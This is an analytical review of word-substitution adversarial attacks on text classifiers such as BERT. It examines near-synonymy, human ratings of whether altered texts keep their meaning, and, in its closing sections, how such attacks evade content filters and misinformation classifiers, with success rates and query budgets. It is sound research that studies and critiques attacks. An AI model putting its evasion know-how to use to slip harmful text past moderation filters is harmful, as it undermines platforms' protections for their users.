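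Few pairs of words are fully interchangeable. Edmonds and Hirst quote the linguist Alan Cruse, who wrote that "natural languages abhor absolute synonyms just as nature abhors a vacuum." Word meanings keep shifting, so if two words did mean exactly the same thing, one would probably fall out of use or acquire a different nuance. The best candidates for absolute synonyms are technical terms and regional variants such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck", but swapping even these changes the style of a sentence.

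Cruse also defined two looser relations. Cognitive synonyms, such as "violin" and "fiddle", can replace each other without making a true sentence false, although the tone may change. Swapping near-synonyms in Cruse's narrower sense, such as "misty" and "foggy", can make a true sentence false, but the meaning stays similar. "It was misty but not foggy" makes sense, while "she played the fiddle but not the violin" is close to a contradiction. In a film review, replacing "film" with "movie" keeps a true sentence true. Replacing "bad" with "terrible" may not, because a film can be bad without being terrible.

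Edmonds and Hirst object that this boundary depends on the granularity, or level of detail, at which one describes meaning. Any two words are cognitive synonyms in a very coarse description, because every word stands for a "thing", while a very fine description may separate any pair. They therefore treat both of Cruse's relations as near-synonymy and set the level of detail by comparing languages. If several languages have reasonable words for the same concept, the words for it in each language form a set of near-synonyms. "Forest" and "woods" belong together partly because the German word "Wald" covers forests and some woods.

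### A shared core and its differences

Edmonds and Hirst designed their account for programs that translate or generate text, which have to choose between words like "error", "mistake" and "blunder". In their model, near-synonyms share a core meaning, and each word differs from the others in its own way. The core meaning of these words is that a person does something that departs from the proper course. The descriptions of their differences come from a dictionary of synonyms.

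| Word | Blame | Other implications | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| error | some | straying from a proper course | none |
| mistake | less than "error", sometimes none | misunderstanding or inadvertence | neutral |
| blunder | more than "error" | ignorance or stupidity | pejorative |

The model records such differences in a fixed format. For example, the entry for "blunder" includes

(usually, medium, implication, stupidity)

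The four parts are how often the word conveys the idea, how strongly, how directly, and what the idea is. A critic who calls the casting a blunder usually implies that somebody was stupid. Because this is only implied, the critic can withdraw it by adding that anyone might have done the same. The frequencies are rough because, as Edmonds and Hirst admit, nobody yet had a good understanding of how context affects near-synonyms.

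They sort the differences into four broad kinds. Denotational differences concern what a word describes or implies. "Blunder", for example, implies stupidity. A lie and a fib are both deliberate untruths, but a fib is relatively trivial, and somebody may tell an untruth out of ignorance. Differences of attitude concern whether the speaker approves. "Blunder" and "skinny" are pejorative, while "mistake" and "thin" are neutral.

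Stylistic differences include formality and force. "Howler" is an informal word for an amusing blunder, and "annihilate" is more forceful than "ruin". Structural differences concern which words and constructions a word goes with. English speakers say "a slip of the pen" and "a lapse of memory", but not "a lapse of the pen". They can say "give a museum a painting", but with "donate" they have to say "donate a painting to a museum".

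Two words can differ in several of these ways at once, which makes it hard to measure how close they are. Edmonds and Hirst ask whether an extensive wild forest is closer to a small wood that is equally wild or a medium-sized wood that is tame. The answer presumably depends on the purpose of the comparison, but the cosine between two word vectors is the same whatever the purpose. Someone testing a sentiment classifier would want to allow differences in formality and exclude differences in attitude, but a cosine threshold cannot treat the two separately.

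### The differences in actual substitutions

Published attacks provide examples of each kind. The first three rows below come from Alzantot and colleagues' changes to the review with the "terrible" acting, and the other three from TextFooler's output, as quoted by Morris and colleagues.

| Original | Substitute | Main difference | Effect on the correct sentiment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | horrific | degree | none |
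| kids | youngsters | style | none |
| considered | regarded | grammar | none |
| romantic | sappy | attitude | may change it |
| riveting | baffling | evaluation | probably reverses it |
| great | gargantuan | combination with other words | unclear |

"Horrific" is stronger than "terrible" and suggests violence or shock, which makes it an odd word for acting. But it makes the complaint harsher, so the review stays negative. "Regarded" is ungrammatical in the altered review's phrase "the one part I regarded slightly funny" because "regard", unlike "consider", needs "as".

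The TextFooler example with "riveting" is more serious. In the original, the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which the altered version changes to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Motorbike" replaces "ride" in the wrong sense. "Sappy" can describe the same love story as "romantic", but it expresses contempt for it. "Baffling" does not share the core meaning of "riveting", since a film can hold an audience's attention without confusing anyone. BERT labelled the original positive and the altered version negative. Most readers who could make sense of the new sentence would probably agree with both labels, so the attack was counted as a success even though the classifier had arguably made no error.

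"Gargantuan character interaction" has a different fault. "Great" means "very good" in the original, so "gargantuan" is already a doubtful match in meaning, but it would be odd here even as a comment on quantity, because people use it to describe meals, budgets and tasks. Cruse (2006), in *A Glossary of Semantics and Pragmatics*, grades such oddities by what it takes to fix them. The mildest kind disappears when a synonym replaces the odd word, as when "my favourite cactus passed away" becomes "my favourite cactus died". A barking mouse is odder, since fixing it requires a different animal, and no such replacement can fix "feeble hypotenuses". A substitution attack can produce the mild kind by replacing an ordinary word with an odd synonym.

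This oddness can affect meaning as well as style. *Evoking Meaning by Choosing the Right Words* (Edmonds, 1996) states that a word may evoke a special meaning in a context that is unusual for it. A reader might take "gargantuan" as a joke or as sarcasm, and sarcasm would turn praise into a complaint.

Textual entailment is sensitive to small additions of content. For example, "A kid is kicking a ball on the beach" entails "A kid is playing". If an attack changes the second sentence to "A girl is playing", it no longer follows from the first, because the kid may be a boy. The correct label becomes "neutral", meaning that the second sentence could be true or false. Making the same change in the first sentence instead would not affect the label, since a girl is also a kid. Cosine similarity cannot represent this difference in direction, because its value for "kid" and "girl" is the same in either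 order.

The attack's definition of success also matters. Jin and colleagues count any change of label, so changing a pair from "entailment" to "neutral" is a success for TextFooler even if "neutral" has become the right answer. Alzantot and colleagues require a change from "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse, and adding a little content is less likely to make that new label correct.

### The argument behind the attack

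Attacks of this kind rest on an argument that their descriptions seldom spell out:

1. Words with nearby vectors are near-synonyms.
2. Replacing a word with a near-synonym preserves the meaning of the text.
3. A text that keeps its meaning keeps its correct label.
4. Therefore, if the classifier labelled the original correctly and labels the altered text differently, it has made an error.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them has exceptions.

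Words with nearby vectors are not always near-synonyms. They can also be opposites, associated words or synonyms in the wrong sense. Better vectors would remove some of these, but differences between true near-synonyms are also hard to detect. According to Edmonds and Hirst, methods that compute similarity from a corpus give different values to different pairs of near-synonyms, but as of 2002 they could not uncover the subtler differences in how people use the words.

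Later researchers recovered some of this information by searching corpora for it specifically. Inkpen and Hirst (2002), in *Acquiring collocations for lexical choice between near-synonyms*, collected the words that occur with each near-synonym, then tested whether each was a less-preferred partner for the other near-synonyms in the set or an "anti-collocation", a combination to avoid. "Daunting task" and "daunting job" would be such a contrast, since Edmonds and Hirst accept "face a daunting task" but not "face a daunting job". According to a University of Toronto page, an older system trained on hidden features of words chose the correct near-synonym 74.5% of the time in a fill-in-the-blank test. Word distribution therefore provides usable evidence about which near-synonym suits a sentence, but a word that suits the sentence can still change its meaning.

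Near-synonyms, by definition, preserve only part of a word's meaning. The premise that they preserve meaning is true if "meaning" refers to the shared core, but it is then uninformative, since even "mistake" and "blunder" share a core. If "meaning" covers everything a reader takes from the text, including attitude and style, the premise is false for nearly every pair.

The usual argument for an attack has two premises: the substitution preserves meaning, and preserving meaning preserves the correct label. The second premise is more plausible if "meaning" includes everything a word conveys than if it covers only the core. The argument is therefore unreliable if "meaning" is narrow in the first premise and broad in the second. Typically, the evidence shows only that the core meaning survived, but the correct label may depend on something outside the core.

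For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label for the hypothetical classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, even though the question keeps its meaning. If meaning is defined broadly enough to include a word's age, the third premise holds but the second fails, because "wherefore" no longer preserves the meaning of "why". Regional variants raise the same problem for a classifier that separates British from American texts, because swapping even the closest synonyms can change the correct label.

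### Same meaning, same label

A substitution can preserve the meaning, the label, both or neither.

| Meaning | Correct label | Task | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | sentiment | "a dull film" to "a dull movie" |
| kept | changed | dating the English | "why" to "wherefore" |
| changed | kept | sentiment | "terrible acting" to "wooden acting" |
| changed | changed | sentiment | "a riveting ride" to "a baffling ride" |

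"Wooden" is a more specific criticism than "terrible", but both make for a negative review. When the only labels are positive and negative, a substitution can change a review's meaning without changing its correct label. Star ratings from one to five are finer, so replacing "good" with "superb" could move a review from four stars to five.

Which differences matter depends on what the labels distinguish. If a classifier sorts news by topic, a report can call a minister's decision a mistake or a blunder without changing the correct label, since the report is about politics either way. In a sentiment task, replacing "romantic" with "sappy" can change the correct label.

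Differences in attitude matter most in abuse detection. Edmonds and Hirst define a slur as a word for a group of people whose use implies hatred or contempt simply because it is marked as a slur. A neutral name for the same group can share the slur's entire core meaning. Replacing the slur with the neutral name may make a comment no longer abusive, in which case a content filter is right to change its label. (Euphemisms and code words may look neutral but still convey contempt to readers.) Two words could therefore be acceptable substitutes in topic classification but not in abuse detection, so no single candidate set S(w) is right for every classifier.

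Jin and colleagues list the two conditions separately: human readers should give the altered text the same label, and they should judge its meaning to be the same. Attacks nevertheless tend to check only meaning. According to Morris and colleagues, many attacks constrain meaning to make sure that the correct output stays the same. The program cannot check the label without asking a person, so it uses meaning as a proxy.

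### When a small difference does not excuse the classifier

Someone defending the attacks can answer most of these objections by dropping the claim that the substitutions preserve meaning. If readers still give the altered text its original label and the classifier does not, the classifier is wrong, even if the nuances have changed.

The review with the "horrific" acting supports this reply. "Terrible" and "horrific" are not exact synonyms, but nobody would read the altered review as praise. The classifier still labelled it positive. The difference in meaning doesn't justify that label, since "horrific" is the stronger word and should have raised the negative score.

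The same reasoning applies to the entailment example in which Alzantot and colleagues replaced "runner" with "racer". The first sentence was "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", and the altered second sentence was "A racer wants to head for the finish line". A strict reader might answer "neutral", because a runner need not be in a race. The classifier predicted "contradiction" with 43% confidence, which no reading of the two sentences supports, so it was wrong whether or not "racer" preserved the meaning.

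This reply makes the argument sounder but more work to test, because a program can compare vectors but only readers can confirm that the label has stayed the same, and they may disagree about a lukewarm review. The reply also fails for a swap between "riveting" and "baffling", because readers would probably change their verdict along with the classifier.

Keeping the correct label is enough for a researcher looking for faults in a sentiment classifier, so it hardly matters if "terrible" acting becomes "wooden". Someone who wants to get a particular message to readers needs to preserve its meaning. Morris and colleagues describe people sharing illegal copies of a document. The readers know the text is altered and do not mind, as long as it means the same. Odd wording would not be a problem there, but it could reveal the change in an academic paper.

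### Small steps that add up

Near-synonymy is not transitive. One word can be close in meaning to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being close to the third. For example, a reviewer might call a film's direction "meticulous". Changing this to "careful" loses a little praise, "careful" is close to "cautious", and "cautious" is close to "timid". A thesaurus might allow each step, but together they turn a compliment into a complaint.

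Limits on distance allow the same drift. If a and c are each at most ε from b, then a and c may be up to 2ε apart. The angles between word vectors add up in the same way. If the smallest allowed cosine corresponds to an angle θ, then k steps of θ in the same direction produce an angle of kθ, as long as this is no more than 180°. The table shows the lowest possible cosine between the original word and the latest substitute.

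| Smallest cosine allowed per step | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

These are worst cases, since the substitutions in a real chain would rarely all move in the same direction. But a similarity threshold of 0.9, though strict for one substitution, guarantees little similarity to the original word after three.

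An attack cannot drift like this at one position if it defines the candidate set from the original word, because every substitute must then be close to the word the writer chose. TextFooler also visits each word only once, which prevents repeated substitution at the same position. In the genetic attack, the routine that changes a word can start from a text that already contains substitutes, and it measures distance from the word it selects in that text. If it selected the same position twice, it would measure the second distance from the first substitute. Alzantot and colleagues do not say whether their program prevents this.

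Small changes can also add up across a text, even if every substitute is close in meaning to the word it replaces. Suppose a review reads "A simple story, careful direction and an earnest lead performance." An attack could change "simple" to "slight", "careful" to "cautious" and "earnest" to "solemn". If 90 of 100 readers call the original positive and each change lowers that number by 15, it falls to 75, then 60, then 45. The majority verdict is then negative, although any one of the substitutions alone would have left it positive.

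Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change up to 20% of the words in a film review, so a 100-word review can have 20 substitutions. Each one can slightly weaken a compliment or soften a complaint, so somebody has to read the finished text to tell whether the original label is still correct. Checking each word against its substitute would not reveal the total effect, nor would comparing each version with the one before it, as TextFooler's pseudocode does.

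## How often altered texts keep their meaning, according to human readers

In a 2018 study, 92.3% of readers' answers gave the altered texts their original label. In a more recent evaluation, readers found that only 7% of the altered texts preserved the original meaning. The two studies covered different attacks and asked readers different questions, and an altered text can keep its label even if its meaning changes.

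### Four requirements for an altered text

Morris and colleagues distinguish four requirements that an altered text may have to meet and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | What it demands | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text means the same as before | "summer's" to "winter's" |
| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" to "compares" |
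| Overlap | Few characters differ | several heavily misspelled words |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect a change | "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" |

The last change keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that Shakespeare did not write the line, because the earliest record of "gonna" is from 1806. Misspelling attacks drop the grammar requirement and paraphrase attacks drop the overlap requirement, while word substitution attacks are meant to meet all four requirements.

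Morris and colleagues propose asking readers how far they agree that the changes preserve a text's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). An altered text passes if its average rating is at least 4. They test suspicion by showing readers a shuffled mix of original and altered texts and asking them to guess which ones a computer has altered. A program can measure the overlap between the original and altered texts exactly. Morris and colleagues also prefer an automatic checker for grammar, although Chiang and Lee later found that the one Morris and colleagues used misses most wrong verb forms.

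### The attack papers' own studies

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from their originals, from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"). The average was 2.23, only slightly on the "very similar" side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference between the reviews as small.

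Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers per task judge TextFooler's changes to 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 entailment pairs. The readers gave the original and altered texts the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for entailment. Grammar ratings on film reviews fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

The judges also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the texts were dissimilar and the rest similar, or that 18% were ambiguous and none dissimilar.

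### Similar texts and preserved meanings

Morris and colleagues tested the same two attacks with a different question. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful alterations, highlighted the characters that differed, and collected ten ratings of each. Readers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." The average rating was 3.28 out of 5 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below 4.

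The table converts the ratings to a common scale, on which 0 is the worst possible answer and 1 the best.

| Attack | Study | What readers judged | Rating | Common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | similarity, three options | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TextFooler | Morris and colleagues | preserved meaning, 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 0.57 |
| Genetic attack | Alzantot and colleagues | similarity, 4 to 1 | 2.23 | 0.59 |
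| Genetic attack | Morris and colleagues | preserved meaning, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 0.43 |

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the wording of the question. People tend to call two sentences similar if most of the words match, even when the meanings differ. In one of TextFooler's alterations, a film's story that was "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" became "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". Eleven of the thirteen words are the same, so a reader could fairly call the two versions similar. But a reader asked whether the changes preserve the meaning has to compare "powerful" with "pompous".

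In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) suspect that inattention adds to the effect. People asked whether two long documents are similar will not bother with the details, so a study should show them the passages that changed.

The wording of the questions probably does not explain the whole gap. Jin and colleagues used film-review sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues used texts altered to fool BERT, which takes slightly more changes. The judges and the number of possible answers also differed. Neither group asked the same readers both questions about the same texts, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the gap comes from the wording.

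Readers can also misunderstand a question about preserved meaning. When Hauser and colleagues ran a trial, many readers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. These readers may have been judging whether both words fit the same context, and Hauser and colleagues then added a note to rule out that interpretation. They also added test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who answered these strangely. Morris and colleagues had no such test and recommend one for future surveys. Their readers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

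### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues asked readers about individual substitutions instead of whole texts. They collected 100 word pairs from each of four attacks on BERT, plus another 100 pairs per attack shown with a few surrounding words. Readers rated from 1 to 7 whether each replacement preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Words alone | Words in context | Share above 5, in context |
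|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". Readers rated PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, almost as high as TextFooler when they saw only the two words, but well below it when they saw the context. This would be expected if many of PWWS's substitutes are synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word, and it supports Chiang and Lee's counts. BAE had the lowest ratings, even though it sets the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks.

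An altered text usually contains several substitutions, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them are valid. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, the estimate is

P(valid) ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With TextFooler's q of 0.24, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has a 5.8% chance, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Across texts with any number of substitutions, an estimated 4% of TextFooler's and 1% of BAE's are valid. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

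The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Suppose that 100 texts have three substitutions each, all valid in 24 of the texts and all invalid in the other 76. The share of valid substitutions is still 24%, and 24% of the texts are valid, but the formula gives 1.4% for the texts. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate of the share of valid texts is more likely to be too high than too low, partly because readers are probably stricter with a sentence that contains several changes. Without ratings of whole texts, the range of 96% to 99% is much less certain than the ratings in the table.

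### A survey of 378 readers

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured labels and meaning separately. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine attacks designed to fool DistilBERT. Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had altered it. Later, participants saw altered reviews beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

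| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

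Readers labelled TextFooler's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they rated the texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. These results largely reconcile the earlier studies. Most labels stay correct, as Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues said, but much of the meaning is lost, as Morris and colleagues said. For a researcher who only needs the label to stay correct, most of TextFooler's successes are real classifier errors.

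BAE and CLARE take their substitutes from masked language models. Readers gave the altered texts their original label 55.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. In many of the cases where readers chose a different label, the classifier's new label may have been correct.

The suspicion figures are close to those of Morris and colleagues, whose readers suspected 57% of TextFooler's altered sentences and 19% of the originals. But both studies told readers to look for altered texts, and someone reading a review for its content might overlook an odd word. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, so their sample probably has a larger share of heavily altered texts than the attacks normally produce. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words, but the share of correct labels did not depend on it.

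Even readers who suspected a text identified only 45% of the altered words in it. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear".

The survey's grammar results look doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors than of texts without them, and that readers saw fewer errors when more words had changed. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no error. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the correct results are the reverse of those reported, and neither is surprising. That mistake would also explain why CLARE's texts had the most errors by this measure but the fewest when readers compared them with the originals.

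*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested attacks on language models that review academic papers, found altered texts harder to spot. The recruited readers, who had experience of academic writing, struggled to detect synonym substitutions even after they learned that someone had attacked the paper. The two results are compatible, since a few changes are presumably easier to miss in a long technical paper than in a 50-word review.

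### Newer attacks and automatic judges

Altered texts can score high on automatic similarity measures even when readers rate them poorly. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) describe an attack they entered in a 2024 competition. It replaces words with substitutes from a masked language model and can also delete words. On fact-checking texts, it fooled all three target classifiers every time, and the altered texts scored 0.81 to 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of meaning. But readers judged that 7% of a sample preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

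This was the lowest score in the competition's reader evaluation, so it does not represent recent attacks in general. Almost all of the sample also came from attacks on a classifier trained on altered texts. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model produced antonyms and other words that fit the sentence but changed its meaning, and that the deletions caused much of the nonsense.

Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess texts that their 2026 attack and four earlier label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences correctly. Each attack also received a score meant to show whether it succeeded by changing the meaning, where higher is better. The new attack scored 66.2%, and the older ones scored 60.6% to 66.1%.

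These scores are hard to interpret because GPT-4o was also one of the models that Guo and colleagues attacked. If it gives an altered text the wrong label, the attack may have changed the text's meaning, or it may only have caused GPT-4o to misclassify the text. Human readers are needed to tell which happened.

### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues also used readers' ratings to set stricter conditions for TextFooler. Readers rated word pairs with different cosine similarities, and on average they agreed that a replacement preserved the meaning when the similarity was about 0.9. Using this word threshold, Morris and colleagues generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98 based on readers' ratings. They measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for this purpose, and added a grammar checker.

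| Task | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success rate, original attack | Success rate, stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

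The altered sentences also became harder to detect. Readers distinguished them from unaltered sentences with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2% for the original attack. Guessing would give 50%.

On every task, the word-vector threshold limited the attack more than the sentence encoder or the grammar checker did. The attack's success rate was between 52.9% and 87.1% without the threshold, at most 45.0% without the sentence encoder, and at most 15.4% without the grammar checker.

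Morris and colleagues then compared the greedy and genetic searches under identical conditions, using BERT and single sentences from film reviews.

| Conditions | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

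Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for the genetic attack, which made TextFooler's greedy search look better. Under equal conditions, the genetic search was slightly more successful but needed over 40 times as many queries. Changing the conditions shifted the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the search.

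Hauser and colleagues also removed the drift that TextFooler's sentence check allows, by comparing every altered version with the original text. With the same thresholds, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news topics and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### What the remaining failures show

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are "relatively robust" to synonym substitution when the altered texts must preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues likewise find BERT much more robust than the attack papers suggest. Morris and colleagues publish a random sample of ten attempted attacks, in which TextFooler succeeded nine times and the stricter attack only once. That success changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" in a review that the classifier had labelled negative with only 60.8% confidence.

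Success rates of 5% to 15% can still be serious. If the stricter attack were used on a BERT classifier as accurate as the one Jin and colleagues report, the error rate would rise from 3% to about 8% on Yelp reviews and from 9% to about 22% on full film reviews. Some of the errors are also hard to excuse. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

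The stricter attack may also miss valid failures. Hauser and colleagues object that a threshold based on the average rating excludes all the good substitutions below it. They tried looser limits, comparing each altered text with the original. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.85, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of news texts and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.90 lowered the rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Readers did not rate the resulting texts, so the share of valid failures among them is unknown. Some of the stricter attack's own successes may be invalid too, because an average rating of about 4 can include texts that readers rated lower.

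*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of altered texts, is further evidence that valid failures exist. It includes a text only if the text fooled three models and at least four of five readers gave it its original label. Readers rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the texts they saw. The paper states that around 90% of the texts from most attacks were invalid or ambiguous, but this figure includes the 60% to 80% that automatic filters had already removed. The filters removed texts that did not fool all three models or had too many words changed.

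DeBERTa, the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, averaged 60.9 out of 100 on the remaining texts, compared with 92.7 on the ordinary versions of the tasks. The collection also includes misspellings, added text and examples written by people, but DeBERTa scored only 65.1 on the TextFooler texts alone. The scores are low partly because every text from these attacks had already fooled three models. The collection is therefore evidence that valid failures carry over to other models, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

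The numbers don't clearly favor either reading, because one is about the attack and the other is about the classifier. A success rate of 10% is low for an attack once reported to succeed 90% of the time, but high for a classifier whose output should not change when a word is made plural. Despite their title, Hauser and colleagues write that a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis would be worth far more than 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

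### Attackers who do not need natural text

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news, spam and phishing emails must persuade a human reader after passing the classifier, so an altered text that is hard to understand or looks machine-made poses little threat. They accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's aims. In the illegal copying that Morris and colleagues describe, readers effectively collude with the uploader, so a suspicion rate of 60% would not stop the attack from working.

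Removing the grammar checker from the stricter attack raised its success rate by less than two percentage points on every task, because the thresholds for meaning still ruled out most substitutions. This suggests that an attacker might gain little by ignoring grammar, but the thresholds also exclude words that are merely odd, and willing readers may understand text with a low similarity score. One altered review contains the phrase "they does a ok operating of painting this family", which most people could probably still recognise as mild praise for how a film portrays a family. A better test for this kind of attacker would be to show readers only the altered text and ask what the original meant, which none of these studies did.

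## Content filters and refusal classifiers

Researchers count an attack on a film review classifier as a success whichever way the label changes. Someone trying to get a text past a content filter benefits only if the decision changes from "block" to "allow". Many published success rates for filters combine both directions, so they are hard to interpret as measures of evasion.

### What an evader needs

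Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, separate targeted from untargeted attacks in BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation classifiers. A targeted attack starts from an unreliable text that the classifier has caught, and it succeeds if the classifier accepts the altered version. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes in either direction, even when the change makes the classifier block a false article it had wrongly accepted.

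Someone trying to evade a platform's filter usually knows less about the classifier than an attacker in a laboratory. TextFooler needs the classifier's scores to rank words, but Przybyła and colleagues point out that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. Platforms probably also update their classifiers often to keep up with new topics, and they can limit how many texts one account submits. On BODEGA's tasks, TextFooler sent an average of 62 queries for a sentence and 793 for a news article. BODEGA gives attackers the scores and allows unlimited queries, so its success rates are probably higher than an outsider could reach on a real platform.

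The altered text must also still serve the attacker's purpose. A misleading article must still mislead its readers, and an odd word may make them suspicious. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to sort texts for human moderators, rather than to make decisions without human review, because people easily notice many of the alterations. A request to a language model goes to the model instead of a human reader, so it must stay clear enough for the model to answer.

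### When a milder text should pass

A substitution can get a text past a filter because the text has become acceptable. Suppose a website about children's films hides reviews that use contemptuous language, and its filter hides every review that scores 0.7 or more. With invented scores, two substitutions could turn out like this:

| Review | Score | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
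| The plot is moronic. | 0.82 | hide | hide |
| The plot is imbecilic. | 0.58 | show | hide |
| The plot is silly. | 0.31 | show | show |

Both substitutes get the review past the filter, but only "imbecilic" exposes an error. "Silly" is a near-synonym that expresses much less contempt, so the lower score is right, and the change makes the review politer, as the filter was meant to do.

An attack's success rate can be much higher than the share of reviews the filter wrongly shows. If an attack changes words in 200 hidden reviews and the filter then shows 120 of them, the success rate is 60%. If readers find that only 48 of those 120 still break the rule, the filter has wrongly shown 24% of the 200. A developer who treated all 120 as errors would train the filter to hide reviews with substitutes such as "silly", including reviews that break no rule.

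### Misinformation classifiers

On their fake news task, Jin and colleagues found it much harder to make the classifiers label a fake article real than to make them label a real article fake. They give no separate rates for the two directions and remark only that the result matches intuition. The difference may arise because a few suspicious words can make a real article look fake, whereas a fake article may contain dozens of signs that an attack has to remove.

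However, attacks that are "much harder" can still succeed often. The attack left BERT with an accuracy of 19.3%. If half the articles were fake, BERT caught at most 38.6% of the fakes, and only if every article it still labelled correctly was fake. The attack changed about 104 words in an article of average length. The study's human readers did not judge these articles, so nobody checked whether the altered fake articles still made the same false claims.

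BODEGA covers four tasks: recognising articles from heavily biased news sources, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start from a rumour. Przybyła and colleagues attacked an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, an openly available language model from Google. The table shows how often two attacks that substitute words changed the label, averaged over the four classifiers.

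| Task | TextFooler, labels changed | TextFooler, queries | BERT-ATTACK, labels changed | BERT-ATTACK, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 77% | 793 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 62 | 72% | 76 |
| Fact checking | 70% | 110 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | 46% | 654 | 62% | 860 |

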